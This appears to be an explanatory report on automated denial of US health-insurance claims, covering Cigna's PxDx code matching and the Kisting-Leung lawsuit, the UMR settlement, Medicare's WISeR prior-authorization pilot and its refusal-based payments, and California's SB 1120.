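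Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

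The first refusal made a claim that the code check could not support. A mismatch between codes may mean that a test was unnecessary, but it may also mean that a clerk chose the wrong code or that the patient had a good reason for the test that the list omits. To tell which, someone has to look at the record or at least ask the doctor. Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that a second human review may not correct an error, because the Cigna doctor who cited his records reached the same wrong answer as the code check.

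### What 1.2 seconds per claim proves

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, according to documents ProPublica reviewed. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 in a single month and 121,000 in the first two months of the year. One colleague denied more than 80,000 over two months, and another denied more than 63,000. If these figures cover the same period, these three doctors signed nearly nine in ten of the denials.

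At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A doctor who works eight hours a day has about 320 working hours in two months. The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed at other speeds, including the four minutes per decision that a former EviCore physician described.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
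| 0.2 seconds (50 claims in ten seconds) | 17 hours | 0.05 |
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 hours | 63 |

The average leaves little room for careful review of even a small share of the claims. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 1% of them, those 3,000 claims would have taken all 100 hours. If the figures are right, the doctors can't have read the records in more than a tiny fraction of cases, and their review was little more than a signature.

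The arithmetic doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list is medically sound and doctors' offices code their bills accurately, a physician who read every file might have denied nearly all the same claims. As with UnitedHealth's unappealed denials, only an independent check of sampled records would show whether Cigna's denials were correct.

The figures also come from a single investigation. The spreadsheet the reporters saw lists under the heading "PxDx" the number of cases each medical director handled, and former Cigna doctors said those numbers were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, but told the reporters it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them. The patients' lawsuit repeats the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures but cites ProPublica for both, so it does not independently confirm them.

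### Cigna's reply

In a July press release, Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. The fuller version on Cigna's website says that PxDx covers about 50 tests and treatments, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening, all too simple to need prior authorization. Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and the rest make up less than 1% of all the claims it receives. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code, appeal, or discuss it with a medical director.

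Cigna also stresses that PxDx runs after treatment, so it never denies anyone care. The company says most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused service. It also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna adds that the software only sorts codes, without algorithms or AI, and that Medicare does much the same thing.

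Some of this is persuasive. Paying for every vitamin D test whatever the reason would waste money, and a patient with a disputed bill is in less danger than one whose nursing home coverage has just ended. The 94% figure also allows an estimate of how many claims PxDx approved, which ProPublica could not establish. If the rate was the same in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were among about 5 million claims, and the software paid the other 4.7 million without delay.

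But a 94% payment rate looks less generous compared with what Cigna paid before. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica. The nerve test fits his account. Refusing to pay after treatment can still affect care when the patient needs the treatment again. Randall Rentsch, a plaintiff in the California lawsuit, says Cigna repeatedly refused to pay for a series of injections for a herniated disc in his neck. He continued because he was in severe pain, but another patient might have stopped. He says the first two rounds cost $5,014.80, a large sum for a procedure described as "low-cost". Cigna denies sending the first of the refusal letters he describes.

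A refused claim saves money for whoever funds the plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. In other plans, the insurer pays the bills. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna both funded and administered the plans of five of its six plaintiffs.

The comparison with Medicare is only partly right. Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but according to ProPublica they don't reject those claims on medical grounds. Cigna could do the same, returning the bill and asking for a valid code. Instead, it calls the test "not medically necessary", which is a medical judgement that many states require a doctor to review.

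Cigna's own evidence conflicts on who reviews these claims. Its website says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna, in asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit, relied on Muney's explanation in the ProPublica article that PxDx was meant to stop payment for unneeded or harmful care. But in the same article, Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims.

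In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted that it has used PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". That admission matters more than the two sides' dispute over whether PxDx is an "algorithm", a word Cigna again rejected. PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, because it follows fixed steps to a result, though Cigna is right that it isn't machine learning.

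### Whether a signature is a review

California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. PxDx is arguably objective, because it applies the same published list to everyone. Whether it is fair depends on how good the list is and how easily a doctor can correct a code. Calling the investigation thorough is much harder to defend when nobody opens the file. Dave Jones, the former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that he could hardly imagine how a review lasting seconds could comply, and that the practice at least deserved an investigation.

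For the easy cases, Cigna could make a serious argument that doctors did their thinking when they wrote the coverage policy, and that rereading it for each of 60,000 vitamin D tests would add nothing. The argument fails for patients like van Terheyden, whose reason for the test was not picked up by code matching. Former Cigna doctors also said that the claims they signed lacked basic facts such as the patient's sex, so even a conscientious reviewer would have had little to judge by.

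A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator, commenting on the system as a reporter had described it, said that medical directors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement of objective and flexible review. The regulator made no finding against Cigna. HealthLeaders reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee began to look into Cigna after ProPublica's article appeared.

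### What federal law requires of employer plans

Most Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most employer plans and imposes two relevant duties.

When a plan denies a claim, ERISA requires it to give the patient specific reasons in writing and offer a "full and fair review" on appeal. Under the Labor Department's regulations, someone other than the original decision-maker must decide the appeal, without deferring to the first decision. That person must also consult a suitably trained health professional if the denial rests on medical judgement. It is less clear whether ERISA requires a doctor to read the file before the initial decision.

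Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 15,000 of the 300,000 denials would receive a full review on appeal. The complaint puts the share who appeal at about 0.2%, the same figure that plaintiffs use against UnitedHealth and Humana. In this complaint, the figure can be traced to a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces in 2021. People mostly buy those plans for themselves, so Cigna's own estimate is the better guide to PxDx.

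ERISA's other duty requires fiduciaries, the people and companies with discretion over a plan, to act with the care of a prudent person and follow the plan's documents. This duty covers every claim, whether or not the patient appeals, which makes it more useful for challenging a bulk process. If the plan requires a medical director to decide whether care is necessary, leaving that decision to software can be a breach even when the software's decision is correct.

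### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica article. Some of their lawyers also represent the families in the Lokken case. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe the case as a challenge to physicians' use of PxDx to deny claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review".

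The case is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, who had two ultrasounds because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer. Cigna refused to pay for either. But a Cigna medical officer said under oath that the company sends a distinctive letter with every PxDx denial and had not sent her one. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Judge Dale Drozd concluded that PxDx had not reviewed her claims. He reached the same conclusion about two other plaintiffs, and none of the three could challenge the use of the software.

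Cigna argued that its doctors do make the decisions, since the plaintiffs themselves say that doctors use PxDx to deny claims. Judge Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans promise a decision by a medical director, and Cigna read that promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd held that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan, even assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard for interpreting its own plans.

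The plaintiffs also relied on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the facts alleged, the doctors could not even oversee the software at 1.2 seconds per request. He let this claim go ahead too, finding that ERISA does not displace the statute because the statute regulates insurance. He did not decide whether PxDx meets the "thorough, fair and objective" standard, because the state-law claim needed only one valid ground to survive.

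The ruling is the clearest judicial statement so far on signing denials in bulk, but Drozd had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Cigna can still try to show that its doctors did more than push a button. Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He confirmed that the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims under the remaining ERISA claim, but did not decide whether the plaintiffs could also recover money under it.

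By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. Cigna refused to pay for Dababneh's vitamin D test in September 2023, six months after the ProPublica article. According to the complaint, her denial letter indicated that PxDx had reviewed the claim and was signed "Cigna Healthcare", with no doctor's name. Rentsch says that Cigna's 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, and Drozd dismissed his state claim as too late on that basis. His fiduciary claim survived because the mention did not prove that he actually knew what PxDx was before he read about it in 2023.

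Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties are sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a proposed Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx. The documents and depositions should show what the medical directors saw on their screens, which the newspaper account and the pleadings cannot establish.

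On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. The size is plausible, since at the early 2022 pace PxDx would produce about 1.8 million denials a year, some of them for the same patients. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test. The uniform process also helps the plaintiffs, because every claim raises the same question of whether a batch signature counts as a medical director's decision. But the need for the test has to be judged patient by patient, and Cigna is likely to emphasize that. Under the schedule the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until January 11, 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs have until March 15 to reply. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

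### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The federal government has used the same ERISA duties against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary in Wisconsin that runs health plans for employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. In July 2023 the Labor Department sued it for routinely refusing emergency room and urine drug test claims across at least 2,136 plans, according to the department's *US Department of Labor sues Wisconsin-based third-party claims administrator*.

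UMR allegedly refused emergency claims on the basis of diagnosis codes alone, although the plans required it to ask whether a "prudent layperson", someone with ordinary medical knowledge, would have thought the situation an emergency. A man who goes to hospital with chest pain may be diagnosed with heartburn, and the code on his bill then makes the visit look unnecessary even though it was sensible to go. PxDx carries a similar risk because a code can leave out why the patient needed care.

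According to the suit, UMR should have checked whether each drug test was medically necessary, but from 2015 to 2018 it "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *US Labor Department sues UnitedHealth Group over denied claims*). UMR changed its practice only after it found that 98% of the appealed denials for emergency room tests had been reversed, Healthcare Dive reported from the complaint. Even then, it allegedly kept denying every test that did not come from an emergency room or urgent care centre. The UMR case is more extreme than PxDx, which at least checks a claim against a medical policy.

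In February 2025 UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025). Patients with eligible drug test claims would get $68.85 each, and up to $103.27 more with the right documents. UMR would also reprocess the emergency claims and pay a penalty of 10% of the total. The proposed *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) cites the fiduciary duties of prudence and obedience to the plan, along with ERISA's rules on denials. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether bulk denials breach those duties. The company said the settlement concerned administrative processes "no longer in place", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

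## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI companies paid from the spending they avert

Since January 2026, six technology companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot have been checking requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance. CMS, the agency in charge, pays them only when they refuse requests, giving them up to a quarter of the spending their refusals avert. The lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, by comparison, leave open how much the wish to save money influenced the decisions.

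WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Before the pilot, traditional Medicare required prior authorization for only a few things, such as certain outpatient procedures, repeated ambulance trips and some medical equipment. Otherwise, doctors treated their patients and then billed Medicare. The pilot extends prior authorization to a longer list of treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

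Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through another lawsuit. EFF sued CMS for the records in March 2026 and has published them in batches since September.

### The case for checking these treatments

Traditional Medicare pays a fee for each service, so doctors and hospitals earn more when they do more. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited companies to take part, CMS argues that paying this way encourages useless and sometimes fraudulent care. MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that the traditional program spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Needless procedures can also injure people. CMS cites a 2019 study that linked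 treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

CMS also cites its earlier use of prior authorization. After it began requiring approval for five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatments, spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. When it required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, evaluators found no harm to patients as measured by emergency care, hospital stays and deaths. But CMS calls WISeR's payment method novel, so these results are little evidence of how reviewers behave when refusals earn them money.

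Traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on the listed services in 2024, according to KFF figures given in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. That was 5.3% of its spending under Part B, which mainly covers outpatient care. Skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal, accounted for $10.3 billion of the total. Average spending each time a doctor used one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

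Everything else on the list, including spinal injections and nerve implants, therefore cost about $2 billion. The best evidence of waste concerns one type of product, which the pilot covers only in states where Medicare has an active local coverage policy for it. If prices drove much of the increase, Medicare could also save money by paying less per product, without reviewing individual patients' care.

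EFF counts 13 services on the list for 2026. Besides skin substitutes, they include steroid injections near the spine, cement for fractured vertebrae, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and implants that stimulate nerves to treat conditions from incontinence to Parkinson's disease. CMS looked for non-emergency treatments that already had public coverage criteria and that doctors would not generally try first. It also favoured some that software could approve with little manual work.

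### From request to refusal

CMS assigned one company to each state. According to its *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*, the company for Texas is Cohere, the vendor whose software turns faxed notes into data for one insurer.

A Texas doctor who wants to give a patient a steroid injection can ask Cohere for approval first, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills, or she can give the injection and then send the bill. If she asks first, CMS expects an answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. These limits apply only to Cohere, so a request sent through the contractor may take longer, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. An approval is valid for 120 days, and Medicare will pay if the treatment meets the coverage rules and the bill is correct.

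If a doctor treats a patient without requesting prior authorization, the contractor holds her bill and Cohere requests the medical records. She has 45 days to send them, and Cohere then has three days to decide. If she sends nothing, the contractor refuses to pay. Prior authorization is optional, but a doctor who skips it treats the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a critique from HEALTH CARE un-covered, argues that this risk effectively forces doctors to ask first.

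Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review a request before the company refuses it on medical grounds. This is exception review, as at naviHealth. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the clinician must conduct a medical review of the request and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare ...". CMS gives few details of how thorough the review must be. The guide sets no minimum time per file and doesn't require clinicians to reach their own view before they see the software's. Companies can also dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is wrong.

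CMS calls a refusal at this stage a "non-affirmation". The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, and each time can ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition. She cannot formally appeal until she has provided the treatment, sent the bill and had the claim denied. She has to warn the patient in writing before treatment that Medicare will probably not pay.

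This makes appeals harder to use than in Medicare Advantage, where a patient can challenge a refusal before treatment. A pilot patient who wants a nerve stimulator must either find a surgeon who will implant it and risk not being paid, or risk having to pay the bill. Few patients can do either with an expensive implant, so for most the only practical remedy is to resubmit the request, which is decided by the same company that refused it.

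CMS also planned to start exempting doctors with good records in July 2026. A doctor qualifies by making at least 10 requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% approved. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company may check no more than 10 files. Companies may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. They have little financial reason to lower it, because they earn nothing from exempt doctors' requests.

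### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the companies nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, it starts with the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the treatment, excluding the patient's own share. It then subtracts a discount for spending that Medicare would have avoided anyway. The discount equals the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company gets 25% of what remains, and CMS adjusts the result for quality:

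*payment = average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier*

Suppose an implant costs Medicare $10,000 on average and Medicare used to deny 3% of claims for it. Discounting the cost by 3% leaves $9,700, and a company with a good quality score receives 25% of that, or $2,425, for each refusal. When a company refuses a bill after treatment, CMS applies the same percentages to the amount Medicare actually saved on that bill.

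In CMS's guide, the companies' share of averted spending is 25% for every treatment and state. In March 2026 EFF put it at no more than 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

The company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal leads Medicare to pay the claim. CMS takes back any such payment it has already made. CMS pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request, and the company pays for every extra review. CMS argues that these rules give companies a reason to decide correctly the first time.

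The argument has some merit, but a reversal only reduces the company's income from the case to zero, the same as if it had approved the request at once. The company loses only the extra work. If doctors got 80% of wrong refusals of the $10,000 implant reversed, the company would still earn an average of $485 per wrong refusal before costs.

Companies earn much less from refusing cheap treatments. If Medicare would pay $300 for an injection, a company earns about $73 for refusing it, or less than $15 on average if 80% of refusals are reversed. A single conversation between the doctor and the company's specialist could cost more than that. The formula therefore gives companies the most reason to refuse expensive implants and skin substitutes. Many of the complaints so far concern steroid injections, which cost far less, so profit may not be the main reason for those refusals.

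### Whether the quality penalty offsets the incentive

CMS gives each company a quality score every quarter. It planned to base the score on audits of the company's decisions, on measures such as processing time, and on surveys of doctors and patients. A score of 85% or more leaves the company's payment unchanged. A score from 60% to 84% reduces it by 5%, and anything lower reduces it by 10%. Even the worst score therefore only lowers the company's share of the averted spending from 25% to 22.5%.

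But the penalty applies to all of the company's payments for the quarter, so it can cost the company more than it gains from a few wrong refusals. Suppose a company makes 300 refusals in a quarter that stand, all for the $10,000 implant, and earns $727,500 with a good score. The table shows how many such refusals it would need at lower scores to earn at least as much.

| Quality score | Payment per refusal that stands | Refusals needed to earn $727,500 |
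|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | $2,425 | 300 |
| 60% to 84% | $2,304 | 316 |
| Below 60% | $2,183 | 334 |

A company that refused too much and fell into the middle band would still earn more overall if it gained more than 16 extra refusals that stood. Even in the lowest band, 34 would be enough. Once the quality score is below 60%, further mistakes bring no additional penalty. Accuracy is only part of the score, so a company could offset some bad decisions by being fast and courteous.

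The quality adjustment is therefore too small to offset the incentive on its own. CMS has stronger measures. It can withhold payments, demand an improvement plan or remove a company from the pilot. A company earning $727,500 a quarter would lose $2.9 million a year if removed. How much that threat matters depends on whether auditors find the errors and whether CMS would remove the only company reviewing requests in a state.

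CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", as quoted by HEALTH CARE un-covered in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

A flat fee per review would remove the company's reward for refusing, but also its reason to look for waste. CMS could instead keep the 25% payment and fine the company for each refusal that an independent reviewer finds wrong. If reviewers checked every case and the fine were $2,425, the company would expect to profit from refusing the implant only if it thought the refusal was more likely to be right than wrong. If they checked one case in ten, the fine would have to be about ten times as high.

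### Delays, broken software and refusals

CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it, although doctors and Innovaccer, the company that handles Ohio, had warned that they needed more time. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would lack some functions and that nobody had fully tested it. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time for tests with doctors. Until the software was ready, the company planned to approve every request automatically, which it called "the only path available".

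That plan would have defeated the purpose of the pilot, but it should at least have spared patients a wait. But in a feedback survey in March, Ohio doctors complained about long delays. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number, which Medicare's system has to generate for each request and the doctor puts on the bill. Even an automatic approval can therefore be delayed if the computers don't exchange data properly. It is unclear from EFF's account how many requests Innovaccer approved automatically, or for how long. Some of Innovaccer's software was still unfinished in April.

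A request to another company went unanswered for 83 days, and January figures for two companies show that many answers came after the 72-hour limit. The records also describe thousands of doctors and other providers waiting weeks or months for payment, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The listed treatments are not for emergencies, but several are for severe pain. One Ohio respondent watched three patients cry while they waited for approval to have fractured vertebrae treated.

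The companies earn nothing from delay under the formula, because CMS pays only for decisions, and slow answers can lower the quality score. Bad preparation and too few staff better explain the waits. More clinicians and working software would shorten the queue but wouldn't make the decisions more accurate.

Most of the evidence on refusals concerns Washington and Texas. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in *New Report* that 47% of one company's decisions in Washington through March 30 were approvals. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that doctors won approval on the first try for 62% of requests. The table lists these figures alongside what doctors, patients and investigators have reported in each state.

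| State | Company | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Cohere Health | About 62% of requests approved on the first try |
| Washington | Virtix Health | 47% of decisions through March were approvals; CMS demanded a plan for improvement |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Plan to approve everything at launch; waits of two weeks or more |
| Arizona | Zyter | Waits of weeks to discuss a refusal with a clinician |
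| New Jersey | Genzeon | Delays, technical faults and disputed refusals |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Delays, technical faults and disputed refusals |

The two approval rates are not directly comparable, because a request that fails on the first try may succeed later. If Cohere approved 620 of 1,000 requests on the first try and half of the other 380 on resubmission, the final approval rate would be 81%. The Washington figure may mix first requests with resubmissions.

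EFF found that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These rates are far above the 12% of skilled nursing requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in June 2024. But CMS chose the pilot's treatments because it suspected doctors overuse them, so it partly expected a high refusal rate. Some refusals also result from incomplete paperwork, especially when clinics are new to the process.

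HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the records as evidence of "thousands of inappropriate denials", but a count of denials can't establish that they were inappropriate. CMS's audits are supposed to test whether denials were correct, but EFF's list of the released records includes a description of the audit process and no audit results.

Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, had back pain so severe that he could not walk. His doctor requested a steroid injection, Virtix refused it three weeks later, and getting it approved took another four weeks. His wife said the pain clinic had told them Virtix was refusing all of the clinic's requests for this service. Virtix did not respond to the reporters who investigated the case. Fu's June article, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, reported that doctors at the University of Washington had seen several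 patients refused spinal injections or nerve implants for incontinence under the pilot. The doctors said they used to schedule such treatments immediately.

Edgerly suffered from both a delay and a refusal, and an improvement in one can hide the other. Virtix could have refused him within three days and still been wrong, assuming his file already contained what the reviewer needed, or approved him after three weeks and still left him in pain for that time.

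CMS has objected mainly to delays and technical problems. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, CMS wrote to at least four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months, asking for information or for plans to correct slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. About six months into the pilot, a Seattle radio station reported that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called this the agency's first acknowledgement of the pilot's failures, although CMS had already been complaining to companies in private. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages of records.

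EFF has posted those letters with the companies' replies. Cohere has also publicly defended its technology as "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". That claim is consistent with CMS's rules and a 62% approval rate. But as with EviCore's dial, the choice of which requests go to clinicians still affects how many are refused.

House Democrats wrote to CMS asking for some of the missing figures, including decision times, approvals, refusals and appeals, Healthcare Dive reported. CMS said it would review the letter and reply to the members directly.

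### What is known about the software

WISeR is widely called an AI experiment, but the public knows little about the AI it uses. CMS requires "enhanced technologies", and its examples include AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic". A company could meet that requirement with fixed rules like those PxDx uses, and Innovaccer's plan to approve everything would not have needed AI.

EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up). In September, EFF still described the systems as largely unknown, including their training data. The six companies' applications are now public. Zyter says in its application that it uses software infrastructure from Palantir, a large data-analysis firm, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*.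 That detail doesn't explain how Arizona's requests get sorted.

Knowing what the clinicians see would help most. If they see only the patient's record and the coverage criteria, they have to make the judgement themselves. If they also see a recommendation to refuse, with the supporting passages highlighted, busy clinicians may simply agree. EFF argues that human review offers little protection unless reviewers have enough time and the authority to overrule the software, and later experiments on automation bias are relevant to that concern.

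The number of refusals nearly settled the question for Cigna, but it doesn't here. Spending 30 minutes on each of 20,000 refusals would take 10,000 hours, or about 21 clinicians working full time for three months. At four minutes each, three clinicians would be enough. Two companies could plausibly employ either number. CMS could find out by asking how long each clinician spent on each file, and by comparing how often clinicians approve requests that the software did not.

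### Fewer procedures, needed or not

In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a research letter on the pilot's first six months. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University used a national dataset covering 310 million patient records and found that use of the targeted services as a group fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the rest of the country, TechTarget reported. Use of epidural steroid injections, which are given near the spine, fell by about 15%.

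The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If injections had fallen by 12% in the pilot states and risen by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a drop of 15 percentage points, while a before-and-after comparison of the pilot states alone would show only the 12% drop. The method assumes that the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the pilot. The researchers also found no significant change in services that did not require prior authorization, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

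They could not tell whether patients needed the care they did not receive. About 150 of every 1,000 injections that doctors would otherwise have given did not take place. That count would be the same whether most of those injections would have done nothing for the patient, as CMS believes, or would have relieved severe pain.

Some of those injections may also have been delayed rather than prevented. A patient who asked for one in May and received it in July would count toward the drop, and the records describe many such waits. Data for the rest of 2026 should show how much of the drop reverses as the companies work through their backlogs.

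Doctors may also have stopped requesting some tests. In Vermont, requests for scans and heart tests fell sharply after EviCore began reviewing them, though Cigna and the doctors disagreed about why. In the WISeR pilot, the companies earn nothing when a doctor doesn't make a request, so Medicare keeps all of those savings, but the patient has no refusal to appeal.

What happens to the patients next would be better evidence. CMS says it will monitor whether they turn to surgery or new pain medication instead, and it may also track emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. CMS's case will be much stronger if people who go without an injection do as well as similar patients in other states. If many of them end up taking opioids or having surgery, Medicare may have saved a few hundred dollars on the injection and spent far more later. Pain that leads to neither treatment would be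 easy to miss in billing data, so the patient surveys matter too.

### Congress and the future of the pilot

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO did not judge whether the reviews were accurate or the payments sensible. Democrats in both chambers used the decision to introduce resolutions to repeal the pilot under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn an agency's rules. Senate Republicans defeated the attempt that summer in a party-line vote.

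More than 60 members of Congress, led by Representative Mark Pocan, separately asked CMS to commit to winding down the pilot by December 31, 2026. In November, TechTarget reported that efforts to end or defund it were continuing and that CMS still planned to expand it. CMS was also still planning the exemption for doctors with good records, which the companies were supposed to begin granting in July.

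A June 2025 planning document in EFF's records lists services that CMS might add, including cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs without public coverage criteria. CMS acknowledged in the document that it would have to review some of these requests urgently. Adding these services would weaken two of its original protections for patients, which were to choose treatments that could safely wait and to use criteria that any doctor could read. The 83-day wait would also be far more dangerous for a cancer patient than for someone seeking a knee operation.

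## US state laws that forbid denial by AI alone

CMS did not specify how carefully clinicians must review medical denials in the WISeR pilot, and state legislatures have faced the same problem with private insurers. Since 2024, more than ten states have passed laws to stop software from denying care by itself. The laws all require a person to make the decision, but they differ on what that person must do first, and some may allow a physician to approve a machine's recommendation after only a brief look.

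### California's SB 1120

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) took effect in January 2025, and Maryland and Washington later adopted much of its wording. California already required a physician or another competent professional to make medical denials, the rule that the Cigna patients invoke. SB 1120 added rules for insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity before, during or after treatment. The words "other software tool" would probably cover PxDx even if, as Cigna says, it is neither AI nor an algorithm.

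Under the central rule, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a qualified professional may determine medical necessity, "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A physician reviewing a request for a back scan, for example, would have to consider why the doctor ordered it, what treatment the patient has already tried, and any unusual circumstances, such as an earlier cancer.

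The most sensible reading of the rule is that software may approve a request or pass it on, but a person must make any decision against the patient. On that reading, EviCore could still adjust the "dial" that controls how many requests its software sends for human review. A literal reading might prohibit things insurers do every day, because sending a request to a nurse's queue when software could have approved it at once arguably delays care, and an automatic approval is arguably a determination of medical necessity. But the statute also sets conditions for software that makes a "determination", so legislators evidently didn't mean to keep software out altogether.

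SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information and forbids it from relying solely on a "group dataset", meaning data about groups of patients. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis for legislators, gives an example of how such data can mislead. A hospital trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma because they had died less often than other patients. Their death rate was lower because doctors considered them so vulnerable that they automatically gave them extra care.

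That model used a fact about the individual patient, the asthma, and still gave dangerous advice. A rule about the software's inputs would not have caught the mistake, but a physician who wondered why asthma seemed to protect people probably would have. The duties on the human reviewer therefore matter more than those on the software.

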